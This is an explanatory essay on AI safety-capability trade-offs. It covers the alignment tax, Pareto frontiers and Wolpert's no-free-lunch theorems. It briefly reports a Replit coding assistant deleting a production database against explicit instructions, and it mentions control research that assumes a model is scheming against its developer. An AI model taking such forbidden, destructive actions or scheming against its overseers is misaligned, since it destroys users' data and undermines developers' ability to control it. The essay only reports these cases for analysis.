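# Trade-offs in AI development and the claim that there is no free lunch for safety or capability

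## What "no free lunch" means and how trade-offs are measured

"No such thing as a free lunch" is a saying from economics that means someone has to give something up for anything of value, even if the person who enjoys it pays nothing. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to several claims about trade-offs, which are choices where getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another. The most common claim is that developers must give up some performance, money or time to make a system safer or more understandable. Some of these claims are theorems, some are measurements and some are predictions about markets, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

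The original free lunch was food that American saloons gave to anyone who bought a drink, served salty so that customers would buy more. By 1909 the Washington Herald was using the phrase figuratively and adding that somebody has to pay. A fable turned the phrase into an economists' joke. Herman Fetzer told it in his Cleveland Press column in 1933, and Meany's *Editor's Note* reprints the version that the newspaper editor Walter Morrow published in 1938. A king asks for a short text on economics, and his guards shoot half of the economists each time they come back with too many volumes. The last survivor summarizes the subject in eight words: "There ain't no such thing as free lunch."

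### Opportunity cost and the frontier

The saying "there is no free lunch" expresses the idea of opportunity cost, which the economist David R. Henderson defines as the value of the next-best use of a resource. He gives the example of a student who pays $4,000 a year in tuition at a state college while the government adds $8,000. If the student could have earned $20,000 by working instead, the lost income raises the cost of the year from $12,000 to $32,000, and the student bears three quarters of it. Room and board don't count, because the student would have had to eat and sleep somewhere anyway.

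The same accounting works for AI. A company that reserves a thousand processors for a month of safety tests pays for the electricity and gives up whatever it would otherwise have trained on them. If it would have run half of those tests anyway to find out whether the model works, only the other half counts as a cost of safety.

A frontier shows opportunity costs on a graph. OpenStax's *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices* gives the standard example of a society that divides its resources between healthcare and education. The society does not have the resources for some combinations, and others are wasteful because it could have more of both. The frontier is the line between these two groups, where the society cannot get more healthcare without giving up some education, or the reverse. Its slope at any point is the opportunity cost there. Engineers call it the Pareto frontier,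 and they say that one option "dominates" another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

Here are three AI models with invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 60 |

Both A and B dominate C. Whoever built C could have had 10 more points of capability with no loss of safety, or 15 more points of safety with no loss of capability. Moving from C to the frontier therefore requires no trade-off, only the effort of finding out how. Choosing between A and B does involve a trade-off, because the model with 15 more points of safety has 10 fewer points of capability. Which one is better depends on what the buyer cares about. If somebody invents a method that gives 82 for capability and 78 for safety, it beats A and B on both measures. The frontier then shifts outward, and A and B fall inside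 it along with C.

The loss that researchers report from a safety measure depends heavily on the model they start from. A team that starts from C and ends at B will report no loss, while a team that starts from A and also ends at B will report a loss of 10 points. Both measurements are correct. A claim that a safety measure causes no loss should therefore be based on a comparison with the best model the developer could have built without the measure.

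The new method still involves trade-offs. Its developer may be able to tune it to 86 and 70 as well, and would then have to choose again, but from a better set of options.

The rate at which one good trades for another also changes along a frontier. In the OpenStax example, the first money a society moves from hospitals to schools reduces health only slightly, because it was paying for treatments that hardly helped anyone. The last move turns the remaining doctors into science teachers, which sacrifices a great deal of health for a very small gain in education. Economists call this the law of increasing opportunity cost. If AI safety follows the same pattern (an assumption, though a natural one), then the small sacrifice required by the first safeguards is weak evidence about how much the next ones will require.

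*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, uses this picture to separate two ways of making AI development safer. Better safety techniques push the frontier out, so the developer gets more safety for the same sacrifice. A larger safety budget, or a greater willingness to give up usefulness or speed, moves the developer along its existing frontier.

### What the scores stand for

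Capability is how well a system performs tasks at its best. Safety is how well it avoids causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of aims nobody intended. Reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how well it signals when it may be wrong. Interpretability is how well people can understand how the system reaches its outputs.

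Two AI systems can be equally capable but not equally reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. They run each task several times and average (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs, so their accuracy is the same. The first succeeds half the time on every task, so *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. A customer could rely on the second agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the first would fail half the time on any task.

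Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, by which they mean only that failures do limited damage. They leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

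One of their cases shows that a system can have some of these qualities and lack others. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live kind that a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could do useful work, and the deletion is not evidence otherwise. But it ignored a plain instruction, which is a failure of reliability, and that one lapse destroyed live data, which is a failure of safety. Interpretability is also separate, because a full explanation of why the assistant issued the command would have helped engineers afterwards but would not by itself have prevented the deletion.

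Capability isn't a single quantity either, as Beren Millidge argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023). Training a raw language model to follow instructions greatly narrows the range of text it will produce. This makes the model worth paying for, because much more of the remaining text is useful. Millidge also notes that nobody today has a commercial use for a system that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer could rule out that ability while losing almost no commercial value. A model may therefore score lower on some capability test without any customer noticing the loss.

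Safety is even harder to measure. Redwood Research's definitions vary with the question. Sometimes it counts usefulness as speed, so a safeguard might slow everything the developer does by 20%. In its research on controlling untrusted models, it judges safety by the probability of a catastrophe, assuming the model is scheming against its developer. No one can observe that probability directly, but a developer can see how much a safeguard delays its work. The downsides of safeguards are often easier to measure than the benefits, and published numbers tend to cover what is easy to measure.

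### The alignment tax

The capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2017 he argued that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more if that was less, even if both had the same ideas and computing power. The earliest use of the term in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, he saw two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them. The other is to reduce it by making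 the algorithms easier to align. In terms of the frontier, persuasion and agreements move developers along it, while making algorithms easier to align pushes it out.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Researchers had usually measured it in benchmark points, which are hard to translate into money. Leike proposed measuring the extra computing the aligned model needs during use to match the unaligned model's score. If it has to produce two answers each time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. That figure assumes the four answers come on top of a first attempt; if the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30%.

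A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that work would have taken a similar effort on a model ten times larger or smaller. But he expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models, because a model that costs more to develop justifies a bigger alignment team.

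A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one that is fit to release. For GPT-3, the delay was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could finish within three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect this to last indefinitely, because the methods of the time depended on people judging a model's work, and more capable models would do work that people struggle to judge.

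A technique can do well on one measure and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division into performance, cost and date. It rates training advanced AIs to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but poor on date because the systems would arrive late.

How much a given tax rate adds to total costs also depends on what is taxed. Leike imagines a company that uses AI to do its alignment research, at 1% of the cost of developing its next model. A tax of 1,000% on that research would bring the bill to only 11% of the model's development cost. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies similar reasoning to deployed AI systems, and proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If such agents cost ten times as much and handled 1% of the work,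 the total bill would rise by 9%. The proposal depends on somebody recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, which is its weak point.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes. With a tax of zero, aligning a system sacrifices nothing, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. On Leike's measure, the maximum tax would be infinite because no amount of extra computing would restore the lost performance.

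The tax can also be negative, meaning the safer system is more useful. Companies then adopt the safety technique out of self-interest. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some techniques already work this way, and two replies to it concern what to measure. One reader applied opportunity cost, arguing that the money a company spends on alignment is still a tax if it could have bought the same improvement for less by other means. Another pointed out that alignment work may improve today's products while a safe version of some far more powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one, so the tax could be negative now and large and positive later.

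Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) lets the safety tax vary with the level of capability. This general curve includes as special cases both the tax that eventually disappears, which people imagine when they talk of "solving" alignment, and the constant share of resources, forever, that people imagine when they talk of "paying" for it.

The term "alignment tax" had no formal mathematical definition for years, until *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) supplied one. Young treats safety as a direction in the space of a model's internal representations and capability as a subspace, roughly a flat sheet of directions. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that subspace. If the safety direction has length one, the rate is 0 when it is at right angles to the subspace and 1 when it lies entirely within it. Because a square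 cannot be less than zero, the tax rate cannot be negative under this definition.

### One phrase, different claims

"No free lunch" is also the name of a theorem about learning methods. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other. The theorem is not about safety, and it can't be used to calculate how much a developer gives up by adding a filter that blocks questions about weapons.

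It takes an experiment to find out how much a particular safety measure lowers a particular model's benchmark scores or how much extra computing it requires, and the result may not hold for other measures. It can even change within a single project. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, the model got worse at some question-answering and translation benchmarks, but Leike reports that mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the decline.

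The economic claim is about who bears the burden of a trade-off. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that first inconvenienced customers by getting in the way of some legitimate uses. The safeguards may then have hurt OpenAI, since the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney spread more widely, though Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too. Without the safeguards, the burden would have fallen on anyone harmed by the resulting images. A company deciding how careful to be tends to feel these burdens unequally. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* explains that before a launch, the danger of losing to a faster rival is more vivid than an accident that may never happen.

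People give three main answers to whether AI safety requires trade-offs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that it does, because every developer must decide how long to test a system and how much freedom to give it. Others think the conflict is largely a myth. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues this about interpretability and accuracy, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* comes close to arguing it about safety. Leike and Christiano take the middle view that the alignment tax is real but research can shrink it. These positions overlap, since Byrnes also wants the tax to be as low as possible, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that even a developer with better techniques would sometimes have to choose between a little more performance and a little more safety. The three camps disagree mainly about how far the frontier can still move, and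 whether it will move soon enough to matter.

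## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about computer methods that learn from examples or search for good solutions. If every logically possible problem counts equally, every method has the same average score, so a method that beats another on some problems must lose to it on others. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) and Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) proved this for learning, and Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) proved it for search. Wolpert credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name. Wolpert and Macready explain that it fits because an algorithm that does well on one class of problems "necessarily pays for that" with worse results on the rest.

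### A proof by counting

Suppose a program has to learn which of four mushrooms, A, B, C and D, are edible. Each is either edible or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible labellings. The program sees the answers for A, B and C and has to guess the answer for D. If A and B are edible and C is not, two of the 16 labellings still fit.

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
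| yes | yes | no | no |

Whatever the program guesses about D, it is right in one of these cases and wrong in the other. The same holds for each of the eight sets of answers it might have seen for A, B and C. Every rule for guessing is therefore right about D in exactly 8 of the 16 labellings. This is true of a sophisticated statistical method, of answering yes every time, and of answering the opposite of what the examples suggest.

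Nothing here depends on the number four. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short general version. Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of labels, and write |*Y*| for the number of labels. A problem is a function *f* that assigns each input its true label. An algorithm *A* sees the true labels of some inputs, called the training set, and guesses the others. Its error is the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If every possible *f* has equal weight, the average error of any algorithm is

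(|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|.

That is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten, the same error as random guessing. If we fix the labels of every input except one unseen input, the guess for that input is settled, because it depends only on the training labels. Its true label can still be any of the |*Y*| possibilities, and only one of them matches the guess.

Wolpert's 1996 theorem also covers problems in which the link between input and label is partly random. In the notation he later used, it reads

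E(Φ | *d*, *A*) = E(Φ | *d*, *B*),

where *d* is the training set, *A* and *B* are any two algorithms, Φ is the error on inputs outside the training set, and E is the average over all possible problems with equal weights. Schaffer put the same idea as a conservation law: positive performance in some situations comes with an equal amount of negative performance in others.

Besides equal weights, the result requires that the error leave out inputs the algorithm has already seen. If A, B and C counted as well, a program that remembered their labels would average 3.5 right answers out of 4, and a program that forgot them would average 2. All mistakes also have to be equally bad. Suppose the answer is 1, 2 or 3 and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Even with equal weights, always guessing 2 then does better than always guessing 1, with an average penalty of 2/3 instead of 5/3.

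When the conditions hold, methods can share the same spread of results as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine somebody who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history, so no rule gives steadier results than another.

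The consequence people find hardest to accept concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the held-back data. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst. On average over all possible problems, the two do equally well.

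### The theorem for search

In a search problem there are no labels to predict. The aim is to find a good option among many, such as a short route through a hundred cities, by trying options one at a time. Wolpert and Macready let *X* be the finite set of options and *Y* the finite set of possible costs, and the problem is a function *f* that gives each option its cost. A search algorithm *a* looks at the options tried so far, with their costs, and picks a new one to try. After *m* tries it has produced a list of costs, *d*. The theorem is that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any list *d*,

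Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where P is the probability of getting that list and the sum runs over every possible *f*.

For example, if each of three plots of land either has oil or is dry, there are eight possible maps. One prospector drills from left to right. Another starts in the middle, then goes left after finding oil and right after a dry hole. After two holes, each prospector has found oil twice on two of the maps, oil and then nothing on two, nothing and then oil on two, and nothing at all on two. Both therefore strike oil within two holes on six of the eight maps. Adapting to the first result doesn't help the second prospector, because that result gives no information about the remaining plots.

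Averaged over all landscapes, an algorithm that always moves uphill is therefore exactly as good at finding a summit as one that always moves downhill or one that searches at random. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different options tried, not clock time, so an algorithm that needs a year to choose its next option ties with one that needs a millisecond.

Two algorithms that perform equally well on average can still differ on individual problems. One might beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head distinction, and someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters could have reason to prefer one of the two algorithms even under the theorem's assumptions.

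### Inductive bias

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the theorem clashes with intuition. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0.

Most people would answer 0, on the guess that the function leaves every number as it is. Call that guess *f*₁(*x*) = *x*. But

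*f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

fits the examples equally well, if results wrap around after 18 as hours do on a clock. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so it changes nothing there, yet *f*₂(0) is 9. In general, with *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* examples, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and they divide equally among the *k* possible answers for any unseen input. Here 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion. For each answer from 0 to 18, about 15 quintillion of them give that answer for the input 0.

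Statistics textbooks recommend choosing from a small family of functions, because a large family can fit almost any examples, so its fit means little. This advice does not settle the matter either. The straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ form a family of 361 functions that contains *f*₁, and the curves *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ form a family of the same size that contains *f*₂. Readers will rightly suspect that somebody rigged the second family to fit the examples, but a learner with no preferences would have no grounds for that suspicion. A preference for straight lines would not always help anyway. A function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is very easy to describe, but no line in the family fits it well.

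A learning method can generalise only if it has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. For kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from the outputs of similar inputs, AIhub's *a first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) breaks the possible targets down into basic patterns and gives each a "learnability" score for how well the method learns it. The scores add up to the number of training examples, so with a fixed number of examples, a version of the method that is better at smooth patterns has to be worse at others. Collecting more data raises the total, so a method can then improve on some patterns without getting worse at any.

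Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to biases learned from experience, such as expecting simple patterns because they have worked before. The argument treats each past problem as a single example in a larger one. For example, an explorer may have visited 99 islands, each with its own mushrooms A, B, C and D, and found all four edible every time. For the hundredth island, all 16 labellings remain possible, and each continues the record in exactly one way. If every sequence of islands counts equally, the record doesn't help the explorer predict which of the new mushrooms are edible.

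Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. In a vast imaginary population, each creature is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. One number comes up each day, and a creature survives if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with all functions in equal shares, only 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same share as on the first. Selection has not made them any fitter for new numbers. They suggest that actual evolution did better because it did not start from equal shares. Simple mechanisms form by chance more often than complicated ones, so nature had an inductive bias from the start.

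### What equal weighting assumes

All of these ties depend on giving every possible problem the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely whatever the examples show, the examples contain no information about those inputs for any method to extract. Rao and colleagues made a similar objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), soon after Schaffer's paper appeared. They accepted his proof but held that his way of adding up performance matters only in a "uniformly random universe". In Lattimore and Hutter's example, somebody who weighted all sequences of sky colours equally would think, after a thousand years of blue skies, that green was just as likely tomorrow as blue.

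Defenders of the theorems have two replies. One is that unequal weights do not always break the tie. Suppose that each of the three plots of land has a 10% probability of having oil, independently of its neighbours. Dry maps are now far more common than rich ones, yet the order of drilling still makes no difference. For one algorithm to do better than another, the problems need structure that links the seen to the unseen. The other reply, from Wolpert's 1996 paper, is that even if someone believes the real world favours certain problems, there are as many possible ways of favouring problems that help algorithm *A* as there are ways that help *B*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the original assumption, since it gives equal weight to every way of weighting the problems. They add that critics had let Wolpert put the burden of proof on them, when he was the one who needed a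 reason for his weights. Their argument is stronger, because the number of possible cases is not evidence about how often each occurs.

A weaker claim holds without any weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of this in their textbook for learners that see no more than half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a task on which its expected error is above 1/4 while another learner makes no mistakes. This rules out a learner that does well on every task, but one learner could still be better than another on almost every task that matters.

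Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms need a model from the user as well as data. The model is a family of candidate functions, and the guarantees of learning theory are relative to that family. In the 19-number puzzle, if the user supplies the family of straight lines, two examples are enough to single out one line, and if the true function is a line, every later prediction will be right. The theorem doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it does mean that the choice of family has to come from something other than the data, such as the user's knowledge of the subject.

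Wolpert himself puts little weight on the uniform average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he calls it a tool for proving other things and denies that the theorems recommend it as a belief about the world. The formula he considers central has no equal weights in it. For search it reads

P(φ | *A*, *m*) = Σ P(*f*) *D*(*f*).

The left side is the probability that algorithm *A* reaches performance φ after *m* tries. On the right side, P(*f*) is the probability that the world presents problem *f*, and *D*(*f*) is the probability that *A* reaches φ on that problem. The equation separates the world, described by P(*f*), from the algorithm, described by *D*(*f*). The algorithm does well to the extent that it is likely to perform well on the problems the world is likely to present.

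The same is true of learning, as in the mushroom example. Suppose A, B and C have all turned out to be edible, and that in this forest "all four edible" is nine times as common as "all but D edible". A program that guesses D is edible is then right 90% of the time, and one that guesses it isn't is right 10% of the time. The whole difference comes from the nine-to-one ratio, and a programmer who didn't know the ratio would have no formal reason to choose one program over the other. As Wolpert and Macready stress, structure in the world helps only if the algorithm reflects it.

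Wolpert is still interested in cross-validation. Scientists argue about nearly every inductive bias, including the preferences for smooth functions and short explanations, but nobody disputes testing a theory on fresh data. Scientists have not yet managed to state the assumption about P(*f*) that would justify this practice. Wolpert speculates that head-to-head distinctions might one day provide a justification.

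### How much structure real problems share

If performance depends on how well a method fits the world, it matters in practice whether one method can fit most of the problems people have. Lattimore and Hutter argue that a method that prefers simplicity can. They measure the complexity of a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list itself. When simpler problems get more weight, in a way Ray Solomonoff first proposed, some algorithm has an average error below 1/2, so there is a free lunch.

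The free lunch that Lattimore and Hutter prove is small. Their proof uses an algorithm that guesses "1" whenever every training label has been 1. The function that always returns 1 is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however large the problem grows, while the weight of each exception to it shrinks towards zero. The algorithm therefore beats chance, but the proof doesn't establish by how much, and Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result extremely weak.

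Doing much better requires good examples as well as a good bias. Suppose each of the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones is labeled with its first digit. A learner that prefers simple rules and sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will conclude that the label is always 0, and get the other eight wrong. If a separate coin toss decides whether it sees each string, it will very probably find the right rule.

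In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of simplicity in real data. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including well-known image collections, and most of the label sets shrank far below the size that random labels would need. The chance that any program can shorten a string of random labels by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, so the labels that shrank this much almost certainly did not come from the kind of world that the uniform average describes.

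They also tested whether neural networks are biased toward simple patterns outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and flight delays into small images and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables have no visual structure, the networks fitted the true labels more readily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, as did language models with random, untrained weights.

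These results are good evidence that one broad bias suits many real problems. They don't come from a random sample of the world, since people collect datasets where they expect to find a pattern. But the problems people want AI to solve are not a random sample either, for much the same reason.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings but object to the explanation. How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, and any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. Pointing to past success doesn't help, because the explorer on the hundredth island could do that too. Wolpert had made a similar point about Lattimore and Hutter, who assume particular weights and show that some algorithms do better under them, which is consistent with his theorem. These writers agree about the mathematics. David Hume's problem of why the past should be any guide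 to the future remains, but engineers can build on the regularities of the world without having solved it.

### General intelligence

The theorem came up in a public dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised. He said they are terrible at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

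Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general system" to mean one whose design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He conceded that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He still thought that human brains and today's AI models were extremely general, and he found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

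In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, published *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, in which they use the theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence that require competence at everything. They also restate the argument in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it on those. They add that markets and natural selection both reward whoever meets the standard in a particular niche. They think different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry, and they want researchers to aim for systems that quickly learn any useful task.

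The theorem supports the narrowest of these claims. No learner beats chance on average across all possible functions, so no system could meet a definition that requires doing so. Hassabis didn't dispute that. But the theorem doesn't favor specialists. A protein specialist and a generalist perform equally well on average across all possible functions, and the theorem doesn't determine which is better at proteins.

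The theorems also don't determine where a generalist's losses fall. There are more ways to attach yes-or-no labels to 300 inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nearly all of them have no pattern. A system could be excellent at every task anyone has ever cared about and have all its offsetting losses on meaningless ones.

The argument from energy has to be judged on its own, and it depends on how much tasks have in common. If learning one task helps with the next, adding tasks doesn't spread the energy so thin. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that this happens when tasks share structure, but they cite research in which tasks interfere with one another. They also allow that a broad system can match specialists by sending each question to a specialised part of itself, which concedes a good deal to Hassabis. The history traced by Goldblum and colleagues also counts partly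 against Goldfeder and colleagues, because specialised designs for images and text gave way to the transformer, a single kind of network that handles both. However, this history is about designs, and two copies of the same design can still learn quite different tasks.

Hassabis also includes the condition "given enough time and memory (and data)". With enough data, the theorem no longer applies, because it concerns only unseen inputs. Once the program has been told about mushroom D, it has nothing left to guess. For a function without any pattern, though, "enough data" means every answer, and people don't usually call memorising a list intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny part of the problems that exist. That seems right, and it is compatible with everything Hassabis said.

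Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score the results and what resources are available. A system may be general relative to one mix of tasks but fail after a slight change in the mix, if the change adds tasks it does very badly. On this view, LeCun and Hassabis can both have a point because they were applying the same word to different sets of tasks.

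### The reply from universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence of general methods. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting a sequence that consults every possible computer program at once. Each program *i* assigns a probability νᵢ(*x*) to the data *x*, and has a weight *w*ᵢ that halves with each extra bit of length. The combined prediction is

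ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ νᵢ(*x*).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ νᵢ(*x*). If we define a predictor's loss in bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, then the combination's total loss exceeds program *i*'s by at most log₂(1/*w*ᵢ) bits. For a program 100 bits long, this bound is about 100 bits, however long the data. Over a million predictions, it averages about one ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

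This guarantee is weak against a rival with much specialised knowledge, because such a rival is a very long program. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the combined predictor look up everything already available, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, which they call its information vantage point. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that was not already available. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them much better, but nobody can write such a program now.

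The universal predictor's guarantee is relative to other methods. In a world without patterns, it fails like all the others, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that nothing people could realistically build would do much better. This result still requires an inductive bias towards methods that are easy to reach from the learner's current position, and they argue for that bias instead of claiming to derive it from data. The equal-weights theorem compares each method with all others, including clairvoyant ones. If the comparison covers only methods within reach, a single general method can come close to the best of them on every sequence.

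No computer can run the ideal version, however, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a possible rival that calculates the predictor's next guess in about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite. On some sequence, the rival wins by an unlimited margin. Ebtekar and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence that today's AI models lean towards short programs. Their result therefore supports Hassabis on what a general system could learn in principle, but it does not answer LeCun's complaint about finite resources, because the predictor in the proof has unlimited time and memory.

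### The economist's free lunch

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem rests on a symmetry: for every problem on which a guess is right, there is a matching problem on which it is wrong. An economist who doubts that a lunch is free has two different reasons, and neither is part of the theorem. The first is scarcity. Lunch has an opportunity cost because the cook and the kitchen could be doing something else. The second is competition. If there were an easy way to provide the same lunch for less, a competitor would probably have found it by now.

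Economic trade-offs and the no-free-lunch theorem depend on different conditions. If every AI company had twice as many processors, an economist would expect more of everything, but the average error over all possible yes-or-no problems would still be 1/2. If a company had no rivals, an economist would expect it to leave more easy improvements unmade, but the theorem would be unaffected. Weighting the problems differently can make some algorithms better than others on average, but a processor that is busy with one job still can't do another.

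Free lunches are rare in economics, but they occur, as when a developer starts inside the frontier or someone invents a better method. The theorem allows no exceptions when its conditions hold, but no market or laboratory meets those conditions.

Even the word "pays" means different things in the theorem and in economics. In the theorem, an algorithm "pays" for success on patterned problems by failing on patternless ones. But a correct answer to a question nobody will ever ask has no value, so giving it up has no opportunity cost. By an economist's standards, the theorem's lunch can therefore be free. Goldfeder and colleagues switch between mathematical and economic reasoning when they move from the theorem to finite energy and then to competition in markets. Their economic arguments may be sound, but the theorem does not support them.

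### Why no trade-off between safety and capability follows

Under the conservation law, better performance on some problems always means worse performance on others. Those others are all the remaining possible problems, and safety tests are a vanishingly small part of them. The theorem therefore does not require gains on capability tests to lower performance on safety tests.

The four-input case is enough to prove it. Suppose the inputs are four requests to an AI assistant, which sees the right answers to three of them and has to decide whether to help with the fourth. Suppose also that only two of the sixteen labellings ever occur: all yes in the capability test, where every request is harmless, and all no in the safety test, where every request is dangerous. Here are three rules the assistant could follow.

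| Rule for the fourth request | Capability test | Safety test | Right answers over all 16 labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | right | wrong | 8 |
| If the first three answers agree, repeat them; otherwise say yes | right | right | 8 |
| If the first three answers agree, reverse them; otherwise say yes | wrong | wrong | 8 |

All three rules tie over the sixteen labellings, as the theorem requires. But an assistant that switches from always saying yes to repeating a unanimous answer becomes safer and loses no capability. It would now answer wrongly when a harmless request follows three dangerous ones, but that never happens in this example. An assistant that reverses unanimous answers could switch to repeating them and improve on both tests.

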